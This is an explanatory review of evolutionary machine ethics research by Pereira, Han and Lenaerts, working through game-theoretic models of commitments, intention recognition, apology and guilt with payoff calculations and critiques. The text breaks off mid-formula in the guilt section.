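# Evolutionary machine ethics: the research of Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and Tom Lenaerts

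## What is evolutionary machine ethics, and how do its models work?

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could make moral decisions, and of what computer models can teach about morality. Evolutionary machine ethics studies these questions in whole populations, using evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread or die out when agents tend to copy others with higher payoffs. Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and their co-authors give some agents in a simulated population a moral capacity, such as a readiness to apologise or to feel guilty, and calculate whether those agents last among others that lack it. Each agent acts only for its own payoff, so a capacity that spreads must benefit the agents that have it. The researchers take this both as a clue to why people have the capacity and as a reason to consider building it into machines.

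### The researchers and their two surveys

Pereira came to the subject from logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them. Academia Europaea's *Luís Moniz Pereira* places him at Edinburgh's Department of Computational Logic in 1974. Academia Europaea also lists a much-cited 1977 paper in which he and two colleagues compared the logic language Prolog with LISP. The Universidade Nova de Lisboa, where he is now professor emeritus, describes him in its profile *Luis Moniz Pereira* as one of the founders of logic programming.

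Han, of Teesside University in England, is the lead author of many of the population studies. He also programmed the models for Han, Pereira and colleagues' *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (2013), the main paper on commitments. Lenaerts, a computer scientist in Brussels, co-wrote that paper, the papers on apology and the 2017 paper on the first guilt model. Francisco C. Santos, in Lisbon, worked on the early studies of commitment and of intention recognition (using another player's past behaviour to predict what it means to do). Luis Martinez-Vaquero led a 2015 study of apology and forgiveness and contributed to the 2017 guilt model.

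Two surveys summarize this work, neither of them written by Lenaerts. Han and Pereira's *Evolutionary Machine Ethics* appeared in 2019 as a chapter in a handbook of machine ethics. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (Pereira, Han and Lopes, 2021), published in the journal *Entropy*, covers many of the same topics and adds material on counterfactual thinking and on races to develop AI. António Barata Lopes had already written a book on machine ethics with Pereira. The *Entropy* article is a self-described overview "with no new results", and the chapter contains none either. Both surveys leave the equations to the original studies, so readers need to consult those to see what a claim is based on.

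### One agent's reasoning and a population's habits

Pereira and his co-authors divide machine ethics into an individual realm and a collective realm. The individual realm is moral reasoning inside a single agent, which Pereira has studied mainly with the computer scientist Ari Saptawijaya. In *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, the two describe logic programs that determine whether an action is permissible. One test case is a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can divert it onto a side track that loops back towards the five, but a heavy man is on the loop, and his body would stop the trolley.

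The doctrine of double effect allows harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but forbids using harm as a means to that end. To apply it, the program evaluates a counterfactual, whether the five would have been saved if the trolley had not hit the man. It infers the background facts that explain the situation, changes only the fact in question, and checks what follows. The five would have died, so hitting the man is the means of saving them, and the doctrine forbids diverting the trolley. A refinement, the doctrine of triple effect, distinguishes acting *in order that* a harm occurs from acting *because* it will occur. To apply this doctrine, the program also checks whether the man would have escaped if nobody had pushed him onto the track. He would not, because he was already there. Since no deliberate act put him in the way, the doctrine of triple effect permits diverting the trolley.

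In the collective realm, by contrast, the agents are what Pereira and Saptawijaya call "rather simple-minded". Each has a fixed strategy, and the researchers track which strategies spread.

Pereira and Saptawijaya study both reasoning individuals and evolving populations because human morality involves both. Weighing a trolley case takes a mind, but such minds evolved in groups and helped to make those groups' norms. Pereira and Saptawijaya ask whether findings about individuals carry over to populations, and the other way round. For human morality they answer "a resounding 'Yes'", on the grounds that morality needs cognition, concerns groups and must have evolved. Those grounds show that the two realms belong to one subject, but not that a result proved in one holds in the other. Pereira and Saptawijaya themselves leave open which cognitive abilities and circumstances would allow the transfer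 in general. For now, connecting the two realms is mostly a plan, and the agents in the population models do not run the trolley programs.

### Functionalism and the bottom-up method

Han and Pereira justify speaking of guilt in such simple agents by appealing to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour. They trace this view to Alan Turing's work on computation. The same program can run on physically different machines, and below some level of detail the differences between the machines do not matter. If minds are like programs in this respect, then anything that plays the role of guilt is guilt, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. In the models, that role is modest. An agent loses some of its payoff after defecting, and in some versions it then starts to cooperate. Han and Pereira expect such models to show that guilt can serve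 as a moral emotion without a human-like body. They put "emotions" in quotation marks when they mean the software kind, which they describe as heuristics.

Even if anything that plays the full role of guilt is guilt, that premise does not establish how much of the role a loss of payoff and a change of behaviour cover.

Pereira and colleagues study populations because they object to basing machine ethics on either statistics of human opinion or an established moral theory. They argue that consensus is a poor guide to what is right, and that a machine trained on past verdicts may perpetuate past mistakes. They also argue that applying an established theory, such as a Kantian or egalitarian one, "can be expected to exacerbate nascent injustices". They prefer to work from the bottom up, putting agents with simple capacities together, letting them learn from one another, and seeing which norms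 result. As a precedent, they take Turing's advice to study how a mind develops as well as the finished adult mind.

The complaint about consensus is fair. The complaint about moral theories has no worked example to support it, and it is hard to see why it would apply to every theory. The bottom-up method also relies on a moral standard. Before running a model, the modeller chooses to count an outcome as better when there is more cooperation or a higher average payoff.

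### The game

Nearly all the models start from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, though both would do better if both cooperated. Both surveys illustrate it with prison terms. Two suspects get six years each if both stay silent and eight each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one gets two years and the other gets ten. Confessing therefore shortens a suspect's own sentence by four years if the other stays silent and by two if the other confesses. So both confess, and each serves two years more than if both had stayed silent.

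The studies themselves mostly use a tidier version, the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 2 and c = 1, the values behind the main results in Han and colleagues' commitment paper, a player earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
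| **Player defects** | 2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in either column. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly, so the modeller first works out what each strategy earns against every other strategy over the whole match. The table is larger, but the rest of the method stays the same.

### From payoffs to a population

In the basic set-up, any agent can meet any other, and an agent's average payoff is its fitness. In a population of 50 cooperators and 50 defectors, a cooperator averages −0.01 and a defector 1.01, so defectors lead by 1.02. In this game, the lead is the same for every other mix.

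Fitness then drives imitation. Chance picks an agent A and a possible model B, and A switches to B's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi rule:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A)))

Here f_A and f_B are the two agents' payoffs, and β, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly payoffs affect the decision. At β = 0, A copies B with probability 0.5 whatever their payoffs. At very large β, A almost always copies a better earner and almost never a worse one. Suppose B is ahead by 1. With β = 0.1, exp(−0.1) is about 0.905, and p = 1/1.905, or about 0.52. With β = 1, exp(−1) is about 0.368, and p = 1/1.368, or about 0.73. An agent can also copy one that earns less, as *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) points out in its own use of the rule. If A is ahead by 1 instead, it copies B with probability 0.48 at β = 0.1 and 0.27 at β = 1.

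Han and colleagues set β to 0.1 in the commitment paper, while Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) set it to 1 in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, citing earlier models and experiments with people. The rule is not unique to this group. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) still treats it as a common way to model evolution in a population.

If agents only imitated each other, they would eventually all share one strategy and have nothing else to copy. The models therefore add mutation, in which an agent occasionally switches to a random strategy. The researchers assume that mutations are so rare that each mutant's strategy either takes over or disappears before the next mutation occurs. At most two strategies are then present at any time, which makes the mathematics manageable.

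The quantity to calculate is the chance that a single mutant takes over, its fixation probability. Write T⁺(j) for the chance that the number of mutants rises from j to j + 1 in one step, and T⁻(j) for the chance that it falls to j − 1. In a population of N,

ρ = 1/(1 + Σ Π T⁻(j)/T⁺(j)),

where the product runs over j from 1 to i, and the sum over i from 1 to N − 1. Under the Fermi rule each ratio T⁻(j)/T⁺(j) reduces to exp(−β × the mutants' payoff lead), so the sum is easy to do for the donation game. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage has a chance of 1/N, here 0.01. At β = 0.1, one defector among 99 cooperators takes over with probability of about 0.097. One cooperator among 99 defectors manages it about four times in a million. A lead that barely shows in a single act of copying (0.52 against 0.50) becomes overwhelming once it has to hold over a long series of them.

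These chances determine the stationary distribution, the share of time that the population spends with each strategy in the long run. With q strategies, a mutant is equally likely to carry any of the q − 1 that the population is not using, and it then succeeds or fails with the probability just described. This gives a table of the chances of moving from any uniform population to any other. The stationary distribution is the set of shares that applying the table leaves unchanged. For plain cooperators and defectors at β = 0.1, the population spends more than 99.99% of its time in defection, which is the baseline that any moral capacity has to improve on.

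Graphs in these papers often show the "frequency" of a strategy. When mutation is rare, a frequency of 80% means that the whole population uses the strategy 80% of the time, not that 80 in 100 agents use it at any given moment.

### A shortcut, and where it stops

Running these sums for every combination of costs and benefits yields pictures but no general conditions. For those the authors use risk dominance. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if an A mutant is likelier to take over a population of B than a B mutant is to take over a population of A. In a large population this comes down to one line:

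π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B),

where π(A,B) is what A earns against B. The reason is that the ratio of the two takeover chances depends on A's payoff lead summed over every possible mix of the population, from one A to all but one. Averaged over those mixes, an agent meets A and B about equally often. In the donation game cooperation scores 1 − 1 = 0 and defection 2 + 0 = 2, so defection is risk-dominant. No choice of b helps, since the comparison is always b − 2c against b. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), a review of such models, gives the link between takeover chances and risk dominance under the Fermi rule for any intensity of selection. That makes the test sturdier than most results in the field, which hold only when selection is weak.

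The test still compares only two strategies at a time. With more strategies, A may beat B, B may beat C and C may beat A, so the population cycles among them. Only the stationary distribution then shows what share of the time it spends at each. When agents meet only their neighbours, the researchers use simulations instead of formulas. Cimpeanu and colleagues put 900 agents on a square grid, each with four neighbours to play with and copy from. They ran the simulation 30 times for each setting, for a million steps each time, and averaged the results over the last hundred thousand steps. Whether guilt survives turns out to depend a good deal on who meets whom.

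### What "emerge" means

The surveys describe cooperation and morality throughout as "emerging". Han and Pereira explain the term through complex systems, where a pattern arises that one could not have foreseen from the parts. In the models it has a narrower sense, which is that one strategy, or a cycle of strategies, wins out among those the modeller has listed. The basic commitment model has five strategies and Cimpeanu and colleagues' guilt model has six, and the modeller specifies what each does against every other. Mutation only draws from that list, so no agent invents apology or discovers guilt. Pereira and Saptawijaya acknowledge that their strategies do not yet evolve by taking over features of one another.

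Which strategy wins in such a model is often not obvious in advance, but it depends on which strategies the model includes. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who race to bring out an AI product and can either take safety precautions or skip them. When the risk is low and punishment is effective and sets the punisher back little, developers who act safely and punish those who don't can crowd out the risk-takers, even though risk-taking would have been better for everyone. The paper then lets developers promise safety beforehand, allows punishment only for broken promises, and adds a developer who makes no promise and openly takes the risk. The others can't punish this developer, because it has broken no promise, and it displaces the punishers.

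## When do recognising intentions and making agreements sustain cooperation?

Agents that always cooperate die out in these models because they help everyone, including defectors. An agent would do better to help only those who will help in return, but it must first know how the other will act. Pereira's group has modelled agents that work this out from the other's past moves, and agents that ask for a promise and attach a penalty to breaking it.

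### Reading intentions from past moves

The models of intention recognition use the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two older strategies serve as benchmarks. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its own last move if that went well and changes it otherwise. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the two then take turns retaliating. Win-stay-lose-shift repairs such mistakes, but it cooperates with a constant defector every other round.

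In 2011, Han, Pereira and Santos, in *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation*, added a recogniser that remembers the last M rounds. It treats its partner's intention, cooperative or hostile, as a hidden fact that depends on how far the partner trusts it and that shows in the partner's moves. Probability theory then reduces the decision to a score. The recogniser cooperates when

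(2h − 1)x + y ≥ 0,

where x is the number of times it has itself cooperated minus the number of times it has defected, and y is the same figure for the partner. The parameter h, at least 0.5, is the recogniser's optimism about partners who trust it. At h = 0.6, a value the authors use, its own record counts a fifth as much as the partner's.

In an example with M = 2, both players cooperate, and then the partner defects once by accident. The partner's record is now 0 and the recogniser's is 2, so the score is 0.4 and the recogniser cooperates, whereas tit-for-tat would retaliate. If the partner defects again, the score falls to −1.6 and the recogniser defects. If the partner instead defects in the first round, the score is already −0.8, so the recogniser defects straight away.

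Each of the three strategies competed separately against unconditional cooperators and constant defectors. With b/c = 2, one move in a hundred going wrong and β = 0.1, the population consists of recognisers 68% of the time. The figure is 54% for tit-for-tat and 4% for win-stay-lose-shift. With b/c = 3, one move in ten going wrong and β = 1, the figures are 91%, 10% and practically zero respectively. Without mistakes, the recogniser behaves just like tit-for-tat against these opponents, so its whole advantage comes from handling errors better. A longer memory increases that advantage. So does more optimism, unless the errors come early, because an optimistic recogniser takes longer to correct a bad first impression.

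One could call this a forgiving tit-for-tat with a running score. A second model is closer to what "recognising an intention" suggests. Han, Pereira and Santos introduced it in *The Role of Intention Recognition in The Evolution of Cooperative Behavior* and published a longer version, *Corpus-based Intention Recognition in Cooperation Dilemmas*, in 2012. The recogniser starts with a corpus, a record of how four strategies (unconditional cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift) move after each possible outcome of the previous round. They built the corpus by playing every possible sequence of moves against each strategy, 20 times over, in matches of five to ten rounds with a 5% error rate. During a match, the recogniser works out how probable the moves it has seen would be under each strategy, picks the likeliest strategy, and plays whatever earned most against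 it in the corpus. In test matches it identified the strategy correctly 82% of the time. It almost never missed a constant defector, but it identified win-stay-lose-shift only 58% of the time.

The intention recogniser learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat players and defect against constant defectors, but it also defects against anyone it takes for an unconditional cooperator, which is not especially moral. The 2012 paper credits its success to "the unshameful exploitation of unconditional cooperators". When two recognisers play each other without errors, they cooperate for two rounds, each takes the other for an unconditional cooperator, both defect in the third round, and they cooperate from the fourth. The exploitation does help the population by keeping down the number of unconditional cooperators. Among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators can otherwise multiply by chance,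 and defectors then exploit them.

Recognisers are risk-dominant over constant defectors when a match lasts more than 2b/(b − c) rounds, which is four rounds for b = 2 and c = 1. In matches of ten rounds, this means b/c must exceed 1.25. The simulation results are consistent with this, as recognisers start to win at a ratio of about 1.2 and always win from about 1.4. Tit-for-tat starts to win at 1.4 and always wins from 2.1, while win-stay-lose-shift had still not won at 2.4, the highest ratio tested. Recognisers also won a larger contest that included a generous tit-for-tat, which the corpus does not contain. When the contest was run without recognisers, constant defectors won.

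Both surveys report that recognisers prevail and raise cooperation despite the mental cost of recognition, and Han and Pereira add that they do so despite noise. In the 2012 paper, however, whether recognisers prevail depends on the levels of noise and cost. In a population of all five strategies with b/c = 3, recognisers win at every intensity of selection when 1% of moves go wrong. At 5%, they win only when selection is weak, and win-stay-lose-shift wins when it is strong. Against constant defectors alone, recognisers stay risk-dominant up to a cost per round of (b − c)/2 − b/m in matches of m rounds, which is 0.7 for b = 3, c = 1 and m = 10. When win-stay-lose-shift is present, it displaces recognisers at costs well below that, but cooperation persists because win-stay-lose-shift also cooperates.

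A harder problem for the claim about human minds is that no strategy in these models involves hiding intentions, though all three papers mention that people do this.

### Asking for a promise

Agents that recognise intentions need a history of past interactions to infer them from. Strangers who meet only once have no such history, so an agent that wants to know what the other will do has to ask. Han and colleagues modelled this in their 2013 paper on commitments.

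Before a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a proposer offers its partner an agreement in which both promise to cooperate. A partner who accepts and then defects must pay the proposer compensation, δ. The proposer pays an arrangement cost, ε, to set up the agreement. If the partner refuses, they do not play and both earn nothing. The population contains proposers (COMP) and four other types, and the table shows what happens when each of these four meets a proposer.

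| Partner | Response to the proposal | Proposer earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMP | Accepts and cooperates; each pays ε half the time | b − c − ε/2 | b − c − ε/2 |
| C (cooperator) | Accepts and cooperates | b − c − ε | b − c |
| D (defector) | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| FAKE (fake committer) | Accepts, then defects | δ − c − ε | b − δ |
| FREE (free-rider) | Accepts and cooperates | b − c − ε | b − c |

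When nobody proposes an agreement, C cooperates and D, FAKE and FREE all defect, so those three earn nothing from one another. FREE keeps its promises, but it never pays for an agreement and never cooperates without one.

The test of risk dominance now gives the conditions for proposers to do well. Against FREE they need

(b − c − ε/2) + (b − c − ε) > (b − c) + 0,

which simplifies to ε < 2(b − c)/3. Against FAKE they need

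(b − c − ε/2) + (δ − c − ε) > (b − δ) + 0,

which simplifies to δ > c + 3ε/4. Against D the condition is only ε < 2(b − c), so FREE sets the limit. With b = 2 and c = 1, an agreement must cost less than 2/3. If it costs 0.2, the compensation must exceed 1.15.

No amount of compensation protects proposers from C, which gets every benefit of an agreement without bearing its cost, ε. Cooperators therefore gradually spread, various kinds of defectors replace them, and proposers then replace the defectors. The population repeats this cycle but spends most of its time in the proposer stage as long as ε is small. Once ε passes its limit, FREE takes over, followed by D.

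The paper's remedy is a cost-sharing proposer, who refuses to play with anyone who will not pay half of ε. A free-rider who refuses gets no game, and one who agrees earns b − c − ε/2, the same as the proposer. The condition against both kinds becomes b − c − ε/2 > 0, or ε < 2(b − c), so an agreement is worth making as long as it leaves the two parties any gain. With b = 2 and c = 1, the limit on ε rises from 2/3 to 2. The compensation needed against fakers who share the cost falls to c + ε/4. The generous proposer, who pays all of ε, does slightly better than the cost-sharing one only when ε is close to zero.

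### How much compensation is enough?

Han and Pereira also write that raising the compensation brings no further improvement once it reaches roughly the arrangement cost plus the *benefit* of cooperation. Pereira and colleagues repeat this claim. In the 2013 paper, however, the threshold is the arrangement cost plus the *cost* of cooperation.

The two figures differ because they mark different thresholds. The paper's figure, a loose reading of c + 3ε/4, is the least compensation at which proposers hold their own against fakers. The surveys' figure, ε + b, is the point beyond which more compensation hardly matters. The paper shows that such a point exists but gives no formula for it. The surveys' formula nevertheless fits the paper's game. With b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.2, β = 0.1 and 100 agents, proposers make up about 42% of the stationary distribution at the first threshold, δ = 1.15, and about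 69% at the second, δ = 2.2. Raising δ to 4 increases their share only to about 72%. The point where the curve flattens also depends on β and population size, so ε + b is only a rule of thumb for this case.

Both surveys then conclude that contracts need no extreme penalties, because these would make people unwilling to commit. The conclusion follows from the model, but the reason does not. In a one-off game without mistakes, honest agents never pay the compensation, δ, so a huge δ deters only fakers.

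### Who makes the faker pay?

The results so far assume that every faker who owes compensation pays it. Han and colleagues also consider what happens if some don't. If the proposer is paid only with probability p, its average compensation is pδ, and the same conditions hold with pδ in place of δ. At ε = 0.2, δ must be above 2.3 if the proposer collects half the time, and above 11.5 if it collects one time in ten.

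That deals with unreliable enforcement, provided that fakers can afford the larger sums. But the model doesn't explain where p comes from. Somebody has to judge that a promise was broken and extract the payment, and no agent in the model does this or bears its cost, unless ε is meant to cover it. Everyone gains from having agreements enforced, but each would rather leave the work to others. The conclusion is limited to societies with adequate support for arranging agreements and settling disputes. The model shows why agents in such societies would come to propose agreements, but not how a population without that support could acquire it. This weakens the suggestion that natural selection shaped the human capacity for commitment in this way.

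### Free-riders that proposers need

The 2013 calculation assumes that one strategy always takes over before the next mutant arrives. That assumption is doubtful for proposers and free-riders (FREE). Either strategy earns more than the other when only one player uses it, so the two can coexist for a very long time.

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, used a method that allows such mixtures to last. They compared a proposer that pays ε only after learning that its partner will accept with one that pays beforehand and loses the money if the partner refuses. One-off games usually ended in a stable mixture of proposers and free-riders. For b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.25, their formulas give about 86% proposers when payment follows acceptance and 75% when it is made beforehand.

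Removing the free-riders raised cooperation slightly when proposers knew who would accept, and these proposers did well on their own. But when proposers had to pay in advance, removing the free-riders let pure defectors take over the population.

The payoffs suggest why free-riders can help the proposers they exploit to spread. A lone proposer among pure defectors loses ε at every meeting and gains nothing. Free-riders do as well as defectors when nobody proposes, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they make up more than ε/(b − c) of the population, a quarter in this example, a new proposer gains more on average than it loses and can spread. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found no such benefit in repeated games, because a proposer there spreads the loss over many rounds.

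### Agreements and punishment

Many models of cooperation rely instead on costly punishment, in which an agent makes no agreement but later gives up some of its own payoff to inflict a loss on anyone who defected. Han and colleagues found that when agreements and punishment had the same small cost, punishers had to inflict a loss of about 14 to match the cooperation that agreements achieved, whereas the main results on agreements use a compensation of 4.

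Part of this gap comes from the rules, which let a proposer walk away from a partner who refuses and receive the compensation itself, while a punisher has to play with everybody and gains nothing from the loss it inflicts. When arranging agreements uses up a lot of payoff, punishers do better than proposers, because punishment also hits the free-riders who outcompete proposers.

Each method therefore makes up for a weakness in the other. Han and Pereira describe a 2016 study by Han and Lenaerts in which agents that sometimes propose agreements and sometimes punish sustain more cooperation than agents that do only one, especially when making an agreement reduces an agent's payoff only slightly.

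A second study from 2016, by Han alone, deals with antisocial punishment, in which defectors punish cooperators. This can destroy cooperation in models of punishment, but agreements are immune to it because only someone who accepts an agreement and then breaks it owes anything. In Han's model, agents that propose agreements first suppress the antisocial punishers. Agents that cooperate and punish defectors then largely displace the proposers, because they don't give up part of their payoff to make agreements. The population ends up cooperating more than it would with agreements or punishment alone.

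### Groups

In a public goods game, members of a group choose whether to contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied and shared equally among all, including those who gave nothing. Here, a proposer needs agreement from several others and has to decide what to do when some decline.

If some agents refuse to commit, the proposer can cancel the venture, a strategy Han and Pereira label AVOID, or go ahead and limit what non-committers receive, which they label RESTRICT. Both sustain cooperation if arranging agreements uses up little enough payoff. RESTRICT leads to more contributions than AVOID as groups get larger or the common good more valuable, even when restricting access uses up a lot of payoff. Under AVOID, a single refusal ends the venture, and the willing lose the benefit along with the rest. If nine agents in ten are willing to commit, a proposer finds four willing partners for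 a group of five about 66% of the time, but nineteen for a group of twenty only about 14% of the time.

Restriction is not always possible, and a common compromise is for a treaty to enter into force once a minimum number of parties have ratified it. In the group's model of this rule, the best minimum rises with the cost of arranging the agreement and with the temptation to defect. Agreements that last for several encounters need heavier penalties for fakers than one-off agreements.

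A central body can also arrange the agreement and collect a fee from everyone who commits. Nobody then has to volunteer to pay the cost of arranging it, which removes the free-rider problem. This outperforms proposals by individuals but requires a stricter minimum level of participation. The model also assumes that the institution exists and is honest, which leaves a new enforcement problem of how to establish such an institution and keep it honest.

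### When a contract is unnecessary

Agreements fail when they cost too much or when nobody enforces them. Han, Santos and colleagues (2015) reported in *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* that intention recognition can make up for these weaknesses. According to Han and Pereira, an agent should rely on intention recognition, and save the cost of arranging an agreement, when its recognition is accurate and confident enough. Otherwise, it may need a formal agreement.

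The payoffs of the 2013 model give a rough estimate of "well enough". An agent that cooperates without an agreement earns qb − c on average, where q is the probability that its partner also cooperates. With an agreement that sets the compensation equal to b, the agent earns b − c − ε whether its partner keeps the agreement or breaks it. Cooperating without an agreement therefore earns more when q is above 1 − ε/b. For b = 2, the agent must be more than 90% sure that its partner will cooperate if ε = 0.2, and more than 70% sure if ε = 0.6.

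Han and Pereira's examples are buying a house together and sharing a cake. A lawyer's fee is tiny compared with the value of a house, so the buyers would have to be almost certain they could trust each other to go without a contract. A contract for sharing a cake would cost more than the cake is worth.

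## When do apology, forgiveness and guilt survive?

An agreement can fail even when both players are honest. Over many rounds, one of them will eventually defect by mistake, and the other cannot be sure whether it was deliberate. Ending the agreement protects the injured player from a cheat, but loses a good partner if the defection was an accident.

In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (2013), Han, Pereira and colleagues let agents apologise in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. An agent that defects by mistake gives its partner compensation, and the partner cooperates in the next round. A population of such agents can cooperate perfectly, but agents that accept compensation and never give any can exploit it. Han and Pereira report that apology therefore achieves little on its own, and that it works much better when the players have first made an agreement. Players with an agreement also tend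 to use larger apologies, which help to identify those who only pretend to commit. The paper summarises this as "commitments bring about sincerity". An apology counts as sincere if the giver gives up enough of its payoff, and the model does not include regret.

### After an agreement breaks

In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) asked what agents should do after a mistake. In their model, 100 agents play the donation game in random pairs. After each round the match continues with probability 0.9, so matches last ten rounds on average. In each round, a player has a probability α of doing the opposite of what it intended. The main results use a benefit b of 2, a cost c of 1, a compensation δ of 4 and an arrangement cost ε of 0.25, charged once per match.

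An agent's strategy has three parts. The first is whether it proposes agreements, only accepts them, or refuses them. The second is whether it intends to cooperate or defect while an agreement holds. The third is whether it always cooperates, always defects, plays tit-for-tat, or plays tit-for-tat in reverse when there is no agreement. Agents that refuse agreements don't need the second part, so there are 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 strategies.

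The match may or may not go on once an agreement has failed, and the paper compares four rules:

- PP: the players continue both after a refusal and after a break.
- NP: they stop after a refusal but continue after a break.
- PN: they continue after a refusal but stop after a break.
- NN: they stop in both cases.

Mistakes make agreements much shorter. An agreement survives a round only if both players cooperate, so one between two honest players lasts 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − α)²) rounds on average. That is about 8.5 of the ten rounds when α is 0.01 and 3.7 when α is 0.1.

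Without apologies, the most successful agents propose agreements, keep them, and defect in every round after an agreement is broken. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this revenge, but the term is imprecise. These agents defect whenever no agreement is in force, including after they broke one themselves by mistake.

When agents can choose among the four rules, the best strategies mostly keep playing and defect rather than stop. Under the two rules that stop play after a breach, proposers survive only while fewer than about one move in ten goes wrong. PP also produces the most cooperation, about 0.6, with defection at about 0.4. NN shows less defection, but only because many rounds never take place.

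Tit-for-tat does best in the same game when nobody can make agreements and mistakes are rare. When players can make agreements, always defecting outside them does better. This is probably because an agreement already gives honest players most of the benefit of tit-for-tat, while agreements with cheats break down in the first round.

### The price of an apology

In the second version of the model, an agent can apologise after defecting by paying its partner γ. The partner forgives the agent if, and only if, it apologises. Forgiveness keeps the agreement in force, which helps two honest players who make mistakes. It also helps a faker, who defects on purpose in every round and apologises each time.

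The table shows what happens when an honest player meets a faker for ten rounds, with b = 2, c = 1, δ = 4, no mistakes and the arrangement cost left out. For comparison, two honest players earn 10 each.

| Apology | Honest player earns | Faker earns |
|---|---|---|
| None: the agreement ends and both then defect | 3 | −2 |
| γ = 0.5 | −5 | 15 |
| γ = 1.5 | 5 | 5 |

Without apologies, the faker cheats once, pays 4 and gains nothing further. If an apology costs 0.5, the faker can cheat ten times, paying less each time than cooperating would cost, and so earns more than an honest player would in its place. An apology this small is therefore worse than none. If an apology costs 1.5, the faker would do better to cooperate.

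Risk dominance gives the general condition. Per round, two honest proposers earn b − c each. An honest proposer earns γ − c against a faker, which earns b − γ, and two fakers earn nothing because their apologies cancel out. Honest proposers have the advantage if

(b − c) + (γ − c) > (b − γ) + 0,

which simplifies to γ > c. (The paper prints the faker's payoff with a plus sign before γ, but its condition follows only from a minus.) Against fakers who accept agreements without proposing them, the condition is γ > c + 3ε/4, just like the condition on compensation in the one-off game. This charges the whole of ε to a single round. Over R rounds the extra term shrinks to 3ε/(4R), so in practice c is the threshold.

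The simulations give the same result. Once γ reaches c, proposers who cooperate, apologise for their mistakes and forgive those of others become the most successful agents under all four rules. They do best when c < γ < δ, and cooperation then rises well above the level that revenge alone sustains, even when one move in ten goes wrong. When γ is below c, fakers take over and cooperation falls below that level.

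The upper limit on γ comes from encounters between an apologiser and an honest player who never apologises. The apologiser pays γ for its own slips and receives δ for the other's, so it loses on the exchange if γ exceeds δ. Apologisers can still succeed with γ somewhat above δ because they do so well with one another. When one move in ten goes wrong, they stay ahead under PP until γ reaches about 7, above which vengeful strategies return.

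Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also let each agent have its own γ and its own minimum for forgiving others. Agents that demand more than they offer always do badly, since two of them can never forgive each other. The successful values of γ lie in the same range as before, and agents converge on them more closely when mistakes are common. Apology matters less when b is only slightly larger than c.

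Free forgiveness (γ = 0) is advantageous only if the ratio of benefit to cost is high enough. Han and Pereira repeat this condition correctly but don't say that it concerns free forgiveness. Pereira and colleagues reverse it, requiring a large ratio of commitment cost to benefit.

### Guilt as a cost to oneself

An apology transfers payoff from one player to another, whereas guilt, in the group's models, lowers a player's payoff without giving it to anyone else. In 2017, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues gave each agent a counter, g, which starts at zero and rises by one each time the agent does something it considers wrong. When g reaches the agent's threshold, G, the agent can relieve its guilt by punishing itself, which reduces its payoff by k for each point on the counter, and it may also change its behaviour. An agent with G = 0 feels guilty after a single offence, and an agent with an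 infinite G never feels guilty.

In the first version of the model, agents feel guilty whatever their partners feel, and cooperation doesn't emerge. In the second, an agent feels guilty only if a partner who has also defected feels guilty. This social guilt and cooperation spread together.

For example, suppose a guilt-prone agent with G = 0 plays ten rounds against a pure defector, who feels no guilt, with b = 2 and c = 1. Both defect in the first round and earn nothing. If the agent's guilt is non-social, the agent loses k and then cooperates for the remaining nine rounds, losing 1 in each. It ends with −9 − k, and the defector ends with 9 × 2 = 18. If the agent's guilt is social, it sees no guilt in the defector, feels none itself and keeps defecting, so both end with 0. When two agents with social guilt meet, both defect once, lose k and then cooperate for nine rounds, so each ends with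 9 − k.

These totals agree with the payoffs in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025), the latest version of the group's work on guilt in networks. The paper's payoff matrix gives averages per round, which are −(9 + k)/10, 1.8 and (9 − k)/10. It also subtracts an amount from non-social agents' payoffs for observing their partners, which contradicts the definition of those agents, but that amount is zero in this example.

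The definition of social guilt doesn't settle what happens when two agents with social guilt interact. Each feels guilty only if the other does, so the definition allows either both or neither to feel guilty. The model assumes that both do.

The network model also has no mistakes for guilt to correct. Its guilt-prone agents defect deliberately in the first round and in some cases then reform.

### Who meets whom

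Cimpeanu and colleagues put both kinds of guilt into one population and subtract a further amount, s, from social agents' payoffs for the effort of observing others. Each agent follows one of six strategies. Unconditional cooperators and pure defectors feel no guilt. Agents with the other four strategies begin by defecting and feel either social or non-social guilt. With each kind of guilt, some agents reform after feeling guilty, while others keep defecting and feel guilty every time.

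In a well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone, reformers with social guilt must withstand several rivals. Against defectors who feel non-social guilt and never reform, they are risk-dominant over ten rounds if 9k − s > 9c. Guilt must therefore hurt more than cooperating costs. This is the rule for apologies again: wrongdoing has to be more expensive than doing right, or agents will simply pay for it. Against pure defectors, the reformers need

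k + 11s < 9(b − c).

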